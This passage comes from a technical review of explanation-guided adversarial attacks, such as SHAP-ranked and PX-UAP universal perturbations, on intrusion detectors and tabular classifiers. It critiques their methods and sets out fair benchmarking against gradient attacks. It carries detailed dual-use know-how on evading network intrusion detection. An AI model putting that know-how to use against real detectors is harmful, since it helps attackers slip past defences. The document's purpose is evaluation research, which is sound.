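A black-box attacker must query the model to compute SHAP values. According to the SHAP documentation, Kernel SHAP uses $2p + 2048$ feature combinations by default, where $p$ is the number of features. Each combination requires one evaluation per background record. With 48 features and 100 background records, one explanation takes $2{,}144 \times 100 = 214{,}400$ evaluations.

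Other estimators need less computation. ModelOriented, which publishes explanation software, describes one that switches features off one at a time in random order and then on again. A full cycle needs only $2p + 1$ combinations, but the software repeats the cycle until the scores are precise enough. The table compares these computational requirements with those of the attacks on the phishing data, which has 48 features.

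| Use of queries, for one record | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 150 |
| HopSkipJump | at least 160 |
| ZOO | 980 |
| One cycle of permutation SHAP, 1 background record | 97 |
| One cycle of permutation SHAP, 100 background records | 9,700 |
| Kernel SHAP, 1 background record | 2,144 |
| Kernel SHAP, 100 background records | 214,400 |

A single Kernel SHAP explanation with 100 background records uses as many model queries as more than 1,400 runs of Square Attack. Even with one background record, it uses as many as 14 runs. Only a single cycle of the permutation method needs fewer queries than a direct attack, and one cycle with one background record gives a rough estimate that depends heavily on the record chosen. Images require even more queries. By the same formula, a face image with 12,288 values needs 26,624 combinations, enough for hundreds of PGD runs.

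Using one ranking for many records reduces the number of queries per record, as Okada and colleagues did with Kernel SHAP. In the study by Mangiacapre and colleagues, a ranking from 100 flows saved roughly ten tries on each new flow. Each flow has 60 inputs, so a black-box attacker who used Kernel SHAP with one background record would need about 217,000 evaluations to explain those 100 flows. The ranking would save as many queries as it used after about 21,700 new flows if each try takes one query, or after about 1,100 if each try takes 20 because the attacker steps through several values of the feature.

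If the service returns an explanation with every prediction, the attacker needs only one query to get both. A 2026 survey of privacy attacks by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, also titled *SoK*, distinguishes explanations that the target releases from those that the attacker derives. Both count as black-box access, even though deriving an explanation takes many more queries.

Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, attacked services that release explanations. A black-box attack often estimates the gradient by testing random directions, and theirs mixes the returned explanation $e$ into each direction:

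$$u_b = \sqrt{\lambda}\,u + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,e$$

Here $u$ is random, and a smaller $\lambda$ gives the explanation more weight. With a gradient-based explanation, the attack reached the same success rate with a tenth of the queries. The explanation reduces noise in the estimate but can bias it. The squared bias is $(1-\lambda)^2\,\|\nabla f\|_2^2\,(1 - \cos^2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the explanation and the true gradient.

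The saving therefore depends on how closely the explanation resembles the gradient. In the earlier linear model with three features, the cosine between the attribution scores and the gradient was 0.65, so a gradient estimate based on those scores alone would have a squared bias equal to 58% of the gradient's squared length. When the resemblance is poor, Quan and colleagues recommend other methods, such as training a substitute model to reproduce both the predictions and the explanations. Their tenfold saving is strong evidence that a leaked gradient helps a black-box attacker. But a tree ensemble has no useful gradient to leak, and the result doesn't show that influence scores would help as much.

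The closest thing to a controlled test of free influence scores comes from model extraction, where an attacker queries a model to build a copy. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took an existing attack that generates new queries by changing each record's three top-ranked features, and replaced the ranking with a random choice, leaving everything else the same. They tested five kinds of model, including decision trees and random forests, on six tabular datasets, and did not charge the attacker for explanations.

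Ranking by SHAP changed the copy's agreement with the original by an average of −0.16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to 1.35. Ranking by LIME changed it by −0.64 points. Individual results varied widely. On a mushroom dataset, ranking by SHAP raised agreement by 9.8 points with a decision tree and lowered it by 11.2 with logistic regression. A ranking could still be more useful for evasion, because an evasion attack needs one nearby record with the wrong label, whereas a copy needs queries from across the data.

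Another part of the explanation did help. LIME divides each numerical feature into bins, and using the bin edges to choose new values improved agreement by 6.66 points on average and by up to 41. Knowing where to move a feature helped the attacker more than knowing which feature to move, much as in the two-feature example, where the scores omitted the distance to each threshold. By default, the edges are quartiles of the background data. Magara and colleagues also computed them from the attacker's own data, which required no calls for explanations, and the copies were about as good.

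## One perturbation for many network flows

An attacker who uses one ranking for many flows can also use one perturbation, adding the same $\delta$ to every input, including inputs not used to compute it. PX-UAP, the universal attack by Zhang and colleagues, uses integrated gradients to set how much of $\delta$ each feature receives.

### Universal attacks before PX-UAP

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that one barely visible pattern can make a classifier mislabel most natural images. Its algorithm goes through a set of training images one at a time. If the current pattern fails on an image, the algorithm finds a small addition that changes that image's label, adds it to the pattern and projects the result back within the perturbation budget. PX-UAP uses the same outer loop.

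A shared perturbation is harder to find than a separate one for each input, because a change that helps on one input may hurt on another. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, note that earlier universal attacks on ImageNet changed pixels by up to 10 brightness levels, while 2 levels are often enough to do serious damage when the attack can treat each image separately. They propose to maximise the average loss directly:

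$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\{L(x_i + \delta,\, y_i),\ \beta\}$$

Each step follows the gradient averaged over a small batch of inputs. The cap $\beta$ stops a single badly misclassified input from dominating the average. Without the cap, PGD steps on the average loss cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.2% to 13.79%. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes the same idea under the name stochastic PGD. This attack is the obvious gradient attack to compare with PX-UAP.

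*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) also describes universal attacks on intrusion detectors. The researchers ran a version of JSMA that can raise or lower features, and counted how often it changed each feature in each direction. They then combined the $n$ most frequent changes into a universal perturbation, which they call an adversarial sketch. On NSL-KDD, some sketches always fooled the model they came from, and changing only three features sometimes fooled it on more than 80% of the test inputs. Two of the most common changes were setting the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and raising a count of file accesses, both of which were strongly associated with benign traffic in the training data.

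The sketches obey constraints learned from data. If a change selects a service that runs only over TCP, the attack also switches the protocol to TCP and sets features that TCP traffic never uses to zero. Zhang and colleagues cite a later journal version of this work and say that it ignores realistic constraints, including protocol compliance. Their criticism is wrong about protocols but right about equations such as the one for packet rate, which the sketches do not enforce. PX-UAP claims to be the first universal attack on intrusion detectors guided by explanations, but this depends on whether gradients count as explanations. The sketches rely on gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues count as a form of feature attribution, though one without a baseline.

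The direct predecessor of PX-UAP, from the same group, is *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It introduced the grouping of features into modifiable, derived and fixed that PX-UAP uses. It also proposed a new objective, the Pearson correlation between the network's output for the perturbation alone and its output for the altered flow. A high correlation means that the perturbation, not the original flow, largely determines the output.

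With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.04, this attack raised the detector's false negative rate, the share of malicious flows it labels benign, to about 90%. FGSM and BIM, which compute a new perturbation for each flow, raised it to only about 40% under the same constraints. But a per-flow attack could always use the universal perturbation, so the best per-flow attack must do at least as well. BIM therefore missed perturbations that existed within its budget, and the gap is better evidence that BIM searched poorly than that universal attacks are strong.

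### How PX-UAP builds its starting perturbation

The target is a deep Q-network, a reinforcement-learning model that receives a reward for each correct label. It estimates a value for each of the labels "benign" and "malicious" and picks the label with the higher value. In the 2025 paper, the group drew successive flows at random and gave future rewards a weight of only 0.001, so training such a detector is much like training an ordinary classifier.

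PX-UAP begins without attribution scores. Its starting perturbation uses probabilistic robustness, the share of perturbations within a budget that leave the label correct:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x, \varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(x + \delta) = y\}\big]$$

Suppose the model misclassifies every point within a distance $k$ of an altered flow $x + \delta$. Adding $\delta$ to any flow within $k$ of $x$ produces one of these points, so the model misclassifies all such flows that share the label of $x$ when the same $\delta$ is added. A larger $k$ should make $\delta$ work on more flows.

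Zhang and colleagues take 600 seed flows and go through them up to 20 times. When the shared perturbation fails to change a flow's label, the attack updates it in four steps:

1. It runs PGD ten times, once from the flow itself and nine times from random points nearby, with about 50 steps per run.
2. From each adversarial example found, it walks back down the loss until the model gives the correct label again. The largest distance covered is $k^*$.
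3. It computes the gradient of $k^*$ with respect to the original flow.
4. It sets this gradient to zero for every feature an attacker cannot modify, scales it to length $\varepsilon$, adds it to the shared perturbation and projects the sum onto the $L_2$ budget.

The walk measures the distance to one correctly labelled point, but another could be closer in a different direction. The paper's "misclassification-guaranteed" region, which uses this distance as its radius, can therefore contain flows that the model still classifies correctly.

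The algorithm as printed has two further problems. First, PGD can change all 76 features in step 1, but the attack can use only the modifiable ones in step 4, so the search may favour adversarial examples that depend on fixed features. Second, the seed flows come from the whole training set, which includes benign flows. A benign flow that remains benign counts as a failure, and the update then pushes it towards the malicious label, the opposite of what an intruder wants. Using only malicious seeds would fix this second problem.

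One update takes up to about 1,000 gradient computations, half for PGD and half for the walks back, compared with one for a universal attack that takes a single gradient step per flow.

### From integrated gradients to weights

PX-UAP then computes integrated gradients for 10,000 training flows, with the benign output as the function to explain, and averages them. Let $f_0$ be that output and $x'$ the baseline input. The averaged score of feature $i$ is

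$$I_i = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\ (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{500}\sum_{t=1}^{500}\frac{\partial f_0}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{t}{500}(x - x')\Big)$$

The inner sum approximates the integral with 500 points on the line from the baseline to the flow. PX-UAP divides the averaged scores by the largest absolute value, which puts them between −1 and 1, and keeps only the top $n$, setting the rest to zero. If $a$ is the resulting list of scores and $v$ the starting perturbation, the new perturbation is

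$$u_i = v_i\,\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad \delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{u}{\|u\|_2}$$

The fraction is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The last step restores the full budget. The attack then recomputes the derived features, projects again, and keeps whichever of the old and new perturbations has the higher false negative rate on the training data.

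Take three features with scores of 1, −1 and 0, and a starting perturbation that changes each by the same amount.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Softmax weight | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| Change before weighting | 0.577ε | 0.577ε | 0.577ε |
| Change after weighting | 0.931ε | 0.126ε | 0.343ε |

Whether this helps depends on the gradient of the benign output, which the scores do not contain.

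| Gradient | Gain before weighting | Gain after weighting | Best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.5, 1) | 2.60ε | 3.20ε | 3.20ε |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.73ε | 1.40ε | 1.73ε |

In the first case, the weights align the perturbation almost exactly with the gradient. In the second, the starting perturbation is already optimal, and the weights reduce its gain by 19%. In both cases, a small step along the gradient would achieve the best possible gain without any scores.

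Softmax also limits the scores' effect. Rescaling removes the common denominator, so only the ratios between weights affect the result. A score of 1 multiplies a feature's share by 2.72 relative to a feature with a score of 0, and a score of −1 multiplies it by 0.37. PX-UAP therefore adjusts the starting perturbation moderately and can't reverse the direction of any feature's change.

A feature outside the top $n$ has a score of 0, and $e^0 = 1$, so it keeps its weight. With $n = 3$, the attack still changes every feature in the starting perturbation but reweights at most three of them. If the top three features are all fixed, the weighting has no effect, because the starting perturbation is zero for those features and rescaling restores the others.

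### What the theory leaves out

Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the softmax weights. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient of the benign output. Multiplying the starting perturbation $v$ by weights $w$ changes the output, to first order and before rescaling, by

$$\sum_i \bar g_i v_i w_i = \sum_i s_i w_i, \qquad s_i = \bar g_i v_i$$

Their lemma adds the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_i w_i \log w_i$, to the gain. Entropy is highest when all weights are equal, so it discourages the attack from concentrating on one feature. The sum of gain and entropy is largest when $w$ is the softmax of $s$, with a weight of exactly zero for every masked feature. The lemma is correct, but it does not describe PX-UAP, which leaves weight on masked features.

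PX-UAP also uses the averaged integrated gradients in place of $s$. The paper justifies this by completeness, arguing that scores that add up to the change in output preserve the ranking of the features. But completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. In the two-feature example by Sundararajan and colleagues, Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete but rank the features differently.

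The substitution also loses the direction of the starting perturbation. Suppose raising a feature makes a flow look more benign, but the starting perturbation lowers that feature. Then $s_i$ is negative, and the lemma would give the feature a small weight. But its integrated gradient may well be positive, in which case PX-UAP gives it a large weight and amplifies the change in the wrong direction.

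There was no computational reason to use a substitute. Computing $\bar g$ for the same 10,000 flows takes 10,000 gradients, while integrated gradients with 500 points per flow take 5 million.

Even the exact $s$ would not guarantee an improvement, because the argument leaves out the final rescaling. If the gradient is again $(3, 0.5, 1)$ and the starting perturbation already points along it, the values of $s$, scaled to a maximum of 1 as in PX-UAP, are 1, 0.03 and 0.11. Applying their softmax weights reduces the gain after rescaling from 3.20ε to 3.13ε. The paper's "first-order improvement guarantee" therefore holds only for the gain before rescaling, and only with the exact $s$.

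### How much the scores add

The main experiments use the CICIDS2018 dataset, with 76 features scaled from 0 to 1, and a detector with four hidden layers of 64 units. Zhang and colleagues test $L_2$ budgets from 0.04 to 0.15 and average the results over 150 runs. They compare the starting perturbation with five universal attacks: two that raise the activity of neurons throughout the network, two that make its internal response differ from its response to the original flow, and the correlation attack from 2025. They then compare PX-UAP with its starting perturbation.

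| Budget | Starting perturbation against the five other attacks | PX-UAP against its starting perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 to 0.07 | Level at 0.04, then ahead | About 10% better |
| 0.07 to 0.10 | Ahead, but level with the correlation attack at 0.09 | Little difference, except about 5% near 0.075 with $n = 3$ |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | Ahead | Better, most of all with $n = 3$ |

At a budget of 0.04, every universal attack without scores produced a false negative rate of about 20%. At 0.09, the starting perturbation and the correlation attack both reached 72%. The paper does not say whether "10%" means percentage points, which would raise a 20% rate to 30%, or a relative improvement, which would raise it to 22%.

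Most of the advantage over other universal attacks therefore appears before the attack uses the scores. In an ablation test, this advantage came from the gradient of $k^*$. Four simpler versions, which directly add the result of a one-step gradient attack or of PGD, did about as well as the full starting perturbation at budgets below 0.06 but worse at larger ones.

The rule that keeps the better perturbation makes the smaller gain from attribution harder to interpret. Suppose random weights raised the false negative rate by 10 points in half of the runs and lowered it by 10 in the others. Their average effect would be zero, but keeping the better perturbation in each run would produce an average gain of 5 points. The rule uses training data, but most of this gain would carry over to a test set, because a universal perturbation that does better on a large training set will usually do better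 on new flows too.

The paper doesn't report a control with random weights, or with the same scores assigned to features at random, either of which would show how much of the improvement comes from the rule. It also tested four values of $n$ and highlights the best, which makes a chance improvement more likely. In the middle range, the rule produced almost no gain even though it cannot hurt performance on the training data, so the reweighted perturbation must have lost to the original in most of those runs or beaten it only narrowly.

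Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other datasets and three other detectors. Their attacks beat the correlation attack each time, with false negative rates of about 43% on NSL-KDD and 78% on UNSW-NB15. PX-UAP also improved on its starting perturbation for all three detectors. The same selection rule applies to these results. The tests of whether attacks transfer to other models used only the starting perturbation, so they don't show whether attribution helps a black-box attacker.

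None of the comparisons includes an attack on the average loss, like the one by Shafahi and colleagues. The simpler versions in the ablation test follow gradients, but they update the perturbation for one flow at a time, with a step as long as the whole budget. Once the perturbation has reached full length, each update counts as much as all the earlier ones combined, so the last few flows largely determine the result. Zhang and colleagues also tried shorter steps for three attacks (their own, the correlation attack and a basic universal attack), and theirs still performed best. Averaging gradients over a batch addresses the problem more directly, but they didn't test it.

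### Why one vector cannot keep every ratio exact

PX-UAP lets the attacker modify five features: the packet counts and total bytes in each direction, and the duration. It computes eight others from these, including packet rates and average packet sizes, and leaves the remaining 63 fixed. The derived features are difficult to handle with a universal perturbation because the correct change in a ratio depends on the flow. For example, if the shared perturbation adds 2 packets and 1 second, the change in a flow's packet rate depends on its original packet count and duration.

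| Flow | Original rate | New rate | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 packets in 1 second | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| 10 packets in 4 seconds | 2.5 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| 100 packets in 10 seconds | 10 | 9.27 | −0.73 |

No single entry for the rate is right for all three flows, even though two of them start with the same rate. In general, a flow of $p$ packets in $T$ seconds that gains $\Delta p$ packets and $\Delta T$ seconds needs a change in rate of

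$$\Delta r = \frac{T\,\Delta p - p\,\Delta T}{T\,(T + \Delta T)}$$

This depends on $T$ and usually on $p$, so one fixed value can't be correct for flows that differ in length.

According to the paper's text, PX-UAP recomputes derived features for each altered flow, which would make the ratios correct. But the printed algorithm passes only the perturbation to the recomputation step, then adds the resulting vector to the whole training set. Followed literally, it would give nearly every flow the wrong rates.

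If the code does recompute each flow separately, the projection afterwards can break the ratios again, as in the earlier rate example. The derived changes also differ in size between flows, so fitting each altered flow to the same $L_2$ budget would shrink the shared changes by a different factor for each flow. The perturbation would then no longer be universal.

Range limits and whole-number requirements cause similar problems. A shared reduction of 5 packets is possible for a flow of 100 packets but not for a flow of 3. The shared change must also equal a whole number of packets when the features are converted back to their original units, but the printed algorithm has no rounding step.

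Some of the 63 features that PX-UAP holds fixed should change too. In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Rosay, Cheval and colleagues examined CICFlowMeter, the software that extracts these features from traffic, and found that it records the average forward packet length twice under different names. PX-UAP recomputes one copy, "Fwd Seg Size Avg", and leaves the other fixed. If a flow has 10 forward packets and 1,000 forward bytes, both copies are 100. If the attack then adds 10 empty packets, one copy falls to 50 and the other stays at 100, a combination the software could never produce. Duration has the same problem, because the gaps between packets must add up to it and PX-UAP holds the statistics on those gaps fixed.

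Rosay and colleagues studied the 2017 version of the dataset, but the 2018 version comes from the same software. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated features, faulty flow construction and labelling problems among the errors users have reported in both versions. Researchers have since released corrected versions. Some formulas should reproduce the software's faults if the aim is to imitate its records. For example, PX-UAP rounds the ratio of backward to forward packets down to a whole number, which matches a division error that Rosay and colleagues found.

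PX-UAP also treats the number and total size of backward packets as freely modifiable, which *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* does not. This is generous to the attacker, because the machine under attack sends these packets. An intruder can influence its replies but cannot set their number or size directly.

A consistent universal attack would add the same changes to only the modifiable features of each flow, round and clip the results, and recompute every feature that depends on them, including duplicates. The budget would apply only to the shared changes. Zhang and colleagues report false negative rates, accuracy and F1 scores, but no valid success rate, so their results do not show how many of the flows that fooled the detector could exist.

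## What a fair comparison with gradient attacks requires

A guided attack outperforms a gradient attack if it has a higher valid success rate under equal conditions. Both attacks need the same perturbation budget, access to the model, amount of computation and domain constraints, and the tester must tune the gradient attack as carefully as the guided one. Otherwise, the guided attack may perform better for reasons unrelated to attribution scores.

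### How validity can reverse a ranking

Suppose two attacks each alter the same 1,000 malicious flows.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Flows that fool the detector | 900 (90%) | 600 (60%) |
| Share of those flows that are valid | 40% | 95% |
| Flows that fool the detector and are valid | 360 | 570 |
| Valid success rate | 36% | 57% |

Attack A's ordinary success rate is 30 percentage points higher than Attack B's, but its valid success rate is 21 points lower. A would match B's valid success rate if 63% of its successes were valid.

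Multiplying an attack's success rate by its validity rate works only if validity was measured on the flows that fooled the detector. If 90% of the flows altered by A fooled the detector and 40% of all its altered flows were valid, its valid success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 40%. Separate totals for success and validity, like those that Dogoulis and colleagues report, therefore may not show which attack is better.

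Ben-Tov and colleagues divide the number of valid successes by the number of test records, so an attack also gets credit for errors the model makes without it. Their basic network for Adult, a public income dataset, is 86.1% accurate, so an attack that changed nothing could score up to 13.9%. Djilani and colleagues include the unaltered data as a control, which they call the identity attack. El-Mahmoud and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking only records that the model classifies correctly.

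### Separating the scores from the rest of the attack

If an explanation-guided attack that obeys the domain constraints beats ordinary PGD, its lead may come entirely from obeying them. A fairer comparison would use a gradient attack that also handles constraints, such as CAPGD, or CAA, which adds an evolutionary search to CAPGD.

Attack B also has several parts. It might use SHAP to pick five features and its own rule to set their values. A tester can replace one part at a time while keeping the limit of five features. The valid success rates below are invented.

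| How the attack picks features | Values from B's own rule | Values from PGD |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 57% | 63% |
| Shuffled SHAP scores | 49% | 55% |
| Gradient size | 56% | 64% |

Shuffling assigns the same scores to features at random and leaves everything else unchanged. The real scores add 8 points to B's success, so they contain useful information. The shuffled version must keep any step that undoes bad changes or selects the better of two results, such as those in EG-Booster and PX-UAP, and the shuffling should move scores only among modifiable features. Several shuffles are better than one, because a single shuffle could do well by chance.

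Comparing SHAP with a ranking by gradient size shows whether a tester who already has gradients needs SHAP. Here the two rankings do almost equally well. The gradient ranking should multiply each feature's gradient by the distance the feature can move, and include the feature's effect through any features derived from it. Otherwise it will be weaker than necessary.

The gradient attack should also have the same chance to reject bad changes as the guided attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) treats every attack on a limited number of pixels as a search for which pixels to change and what values to give them. Its own attack uses the gradient to propose changes and the loss to decide which to accept. The paper contrasts this with Sparse-RS, a random search that picks pixels without using the gradient and is slow where the gradient is informative. If a guided attack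 tests each change on the model, a gradient ranking without that test is not a fair control.

Running PGD on the features that SHAP picked tests attack B's rule for setting values. In the invented results, PGD finds better values for the same five features. An attack that uses gradients both to pick features and to set their values reaches 64%. Attack B therefore does not outperform gradient attacks, even though it beat ordinary PGD by 21 points and its SHAP scores beat random ones.

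### Equal budgets

The symbol $\varepsilon$ can mean different things in different attacks. Mollard and colleagues set it to 50 for their SHAP attack, where it multiplies the scores, and to 0.2 for FGSM, where it is the change to each pixel.

The number of changed features matters too. In *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, PGD changed 99% to 100% of the features in many configurations. In a comparison with a guided attack that changes three features, an $L_\infty$ budget would favour PGD and an $L_0$ budget would favour the guided attack. A fair test can limit both the number of changed features and the size of each change.

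Average success rates are comparable only if they cover the same range of budgets. In El-Mahmoud and colleagues' attacks before repair, PGD succeeded more often than FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ (74.6% versus 63.7%), but its average success rate was lower (52.86% versus 64.09%). PGD's average matches the mean of its success rates at budgets of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. FGSM's average is higher than its rate at 0.1, so it must include larger budgets, where attacks usually succeed more often.

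It also helps to convert a budget back into the original units. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, a budget of 0.05 lets an attack multiply one plus the value of a typical feature by 1.18. A budget of 0.5 raises that factor to 5, and to about 13 or more for a quarter of the modifiable features. An attack that needs the larger budget may be of little practical interest.

### A gradient attack that works properly

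Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote a checklist for researchers who test defences, because a weak attack makes a defence look strong. A weak gradient attack also makes a guided attack look strong, so much of their advice applies here:

- Don't rely on FGSM alone, since it was never meant to be a strong test.
- Double the number of steps and check that the success rate does not rise.
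- Start from at least ten random points.
- Check that repeated steps beat a single step, that a larger budget never lowers the success rate, and that white-box attacks beat black-box ones.
- Try random search on some inputs. If it finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs work.

Carlini and colleagues warn that following the list is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation.

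In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) show how large the errors can be. They repeated published tests of several defences for image classifiers, using 100 images for each, and fixed the problems they found in the attacks.

| Defence | Robust accuracy, original attack | After fixes | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 10 steps instead of 100 |
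| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Gradients vanished until the attack used raw class scores |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% | Noisy gradients, too few steps and discarded successes |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | 77% | 1% | Tiny gradients that the attack did not rescale, and too few steps |

The discarded successes came from a programming mistake. PGD often passes through an adversarial example and then moves on to a point that the model classifies correctly. In the test of k-winners-take-all, this happened for 23% of the images, and the code returned the last point instead of the successful one. Pintor and colleagues found the same mistake in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries. A guided attack that saves its best result could beat this version of PGD even if its scores didn't help.

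They propose six automatic checks for problems like these. One flags an attack as unfinished if the last ten steps still account for at least 1% of its total improvement in the loss. Another removes the limit on the perturbation, after which the attack should always succeed. This check needs care with flow records, because an attacker who cannot change the fixed features may have no valid way to reach the benign label. A tester should first run it without domain constraints to find out whether the search itself works.

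Step size also needs tuning. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* found that PGD with short steps did worse than FGSM, and recommends setting the step size to each budget divided by the number of steps. An attack that starts from the original record can then reach the edge of its budget only if every step moves a feature in the same direction, so a tester should also try longer steps.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tuned both their own attack and the attacks they compared it with for the valid success rate. This matters because the best settings for ordinary success may make large changes that break the constraints.

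### Counting the cost of explanations

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on image classifiers. Each attack may use up to 2,000 passes through the model per image, including both forward passes to compute outputs and backward passes to compute gradients. The software counts the passes and saves the best adversarial example each attack finds, so the mistake that Pintor and colleagues found cannot cause an attack's successes to be lost.

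For each image, the benchmark records the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found. Together these form an ideal attack, and every real attack gets a score relative to it:

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here $\rho$ is the model's accuracy without an attack, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the ideal attack fools the model every time. $A$ is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget for the real attack, and $A^*$ is the same area for the ideal attack. A score of 1 means the real attack matches the ideal at every budget, and 0 means it never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$.

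Two implementations of the same attack can score very differently. One example is APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the sum of all changes, the original code scored 90.9% and another library's version scored about 26%. The second version used five random starts instead of one and ran out of passes through the model. More restarts are therefore not always better when computation is limited, so a tester should tune each attack under the computation limit used in the final comparison.

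The same limit would restrict many explanations. Integrated gradients with 500 points takes 500 forward and 500 backward passes, half of the allowance. One Kernel SHAP explanation of a phishing record, with 100 background records, takes 214,400 evaluations, about 107 times the allowance. If many records share one ranking, the comparison must state how many and give PGD the same average number of passes per record.

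AttackBench also suggests a stronger baseline than JSMA for attacks that change only a limited number of features. Under an $L_0$ budget, the gradient attack σ-zero had the highest score on both CIFAR-10 (98.4%) and ImageNet (99.8%).

### Held-out data

An attack has settings to choose, such as the number of features $k$. Suppose four values of $k$ each have a true success rate of 50%. If a tester tries each on a different set of 100 records, chance will move each result by about 5 points, and the best of the four will average about 55%. Choosing $k$ on one set of records and measuring the success rate on another removes this false gain.

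Universal perturbations and shared rankings need held-out data even more, because the attack computes them from particular records. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) computes a universal perturbation from 100 to 400 validation records and tests it on 3,000 unseen ones. Using more validation records improved success on unseen data for the LCLD credit dataset but made little difference for the IoMT dataset. A comparison should therefore give both attacks the same number of records to learn from.

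### 576 attacks with and without a saliency map

The largest relevant experiment is by Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*. They split known gradient attacks into six interchangeable parts:

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy, Carlini–Wagner, difference of logits ratio, or none |
| Saliency map | JSMA's, DeepFool's, or none |
| Norm | $L_0$, $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ |
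| Random start | Yes or no |
| Change of variables, which keeps features in range | Yes or no |
| Optimiser | Plain gradient steps, Adam, momentum, or steps that favour staying near the original |

The options combine to give $4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 4 = 576$ attacks, of which 568 were new. PGD, for example, combines cross-entropy, no saliency map, the $L_\infty$ norm, a random start, no change of variables and plain gradient steps. A saliency map reweights the gradient before each step, much as attribution scores do in some guidance rules. One such map comes from DeepFool, an attack that estimates the nearest decision boundary and moves towards it.

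The researchers ran the attacks on four tabular datasets (phishing pages, malware memory records, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They gave each attack white-box access and up to 1,000 steps, and repeated it ten times. As in AttackBench, they compared each attack with the best result any attack achieved at each budget. They also varied how heavily the budget counted computing time.

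Researchers measured the budget each attack needed to push accuracy on MNIST below 1%. JSMA needed an $L_0$ budget of 17% of pixels, while the best $L_0$ attack needed 10% and used no saliency map. The researchers attribute JSMA's weaker result to its saliency map. The best $L_2$ attack also used no map and needed half the budget of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

The best $L_\infty$ attack used DeepFool's saliency map and needed a budget of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for PGD. But under $L_\infty$, DeepFool's formula gives every feature the same weight, so the map can help only by choosing which wrong class to aim for. It can't help against a detector with two labels, because there is only one wrong class.

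To test each part more generally, Sheatsley and colleagues made 1,690 comparisons, each between two options under one condition, such as a particular dataset. After correcting for the number of tests, they found 1,536 significant differences. Using no saliency map was better in 131 of the 187 significant results about saliency maps.

The 70% share understates the advantage of using no map. The total of 1,690 implies 85 comparisons for each pair of saliency options, so at most 170 of the 187 significant comparisons could have included "no map". It therefore won at least 77% of those it was in. However, 63 of the 85 conditions differ only in the norm or the weight on computing time, so its 131 wins are far from independent.

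The result also depends on the model. On CIFAR-10, using no map beat DeepFool's map in about 30% of paired comparisons on an ordinary network and 74% on an adversarially trained one. Rankings of whole attacks changed even more. The ten best $L_2$ attacks on an ordinary MNIST network had a median rank of 445 on the adversarially trained version. Rankings for $L_\infty$ attacks carried over almost perfectly between the two network traffic datasets, but rankings from CIFAR-10 did not carry over to any other dataset. A guided attack's success on images is therefore weak evidence about how well it would work against an intrusion detector.

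Random starts helped in 51 of 83 significant comparisons. However, they were usually a mistake under an $L_0$ budget, which limits how many features an attack can change, because they change many features at once. A gradient attack under this budget should randomise only the features selected for perturbation.

Both saliency maps come from gradients, so the study does not test SHAP or integrated gradients. It also leaves out domain constraints. Still, it is evidence against assuming that reweighting a gradient will improve an attack.

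### The missing experiment

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare attribution-guided attacks with well-tuned gradient attacks under identical constraints while using shuffled attribution scores as a control. Ben-Tov and colleagues compare attacks under the same constraints, but they rank features using gradients.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* already has much of the necessary setup. It compares random changes, FGSM, PGD and a black-box search, all limited to the same 42 features and followed by the same corrections. A tester could add guided attacks to this design, after replacing independent changes to derived features with formulas. The full experiment would need:

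- **Records:** at least 1,000 malicious flows that the detector classifies correctly, and a similar number of rejected applications from a credit dataset.
- **Models:** a neural network and a tree ensemble for each dataset.
- **Attacks:** the six combinations of feature choice and value choice in the table of invented results, plus CAPGD on all modifiable features. For the trees, random search would replace PGD, and measured changes in output would replace the gradient.
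- **Budgets:** limits of 1, 3, 5 and 10 modifiable features, each with the same limits on the size of the changes.
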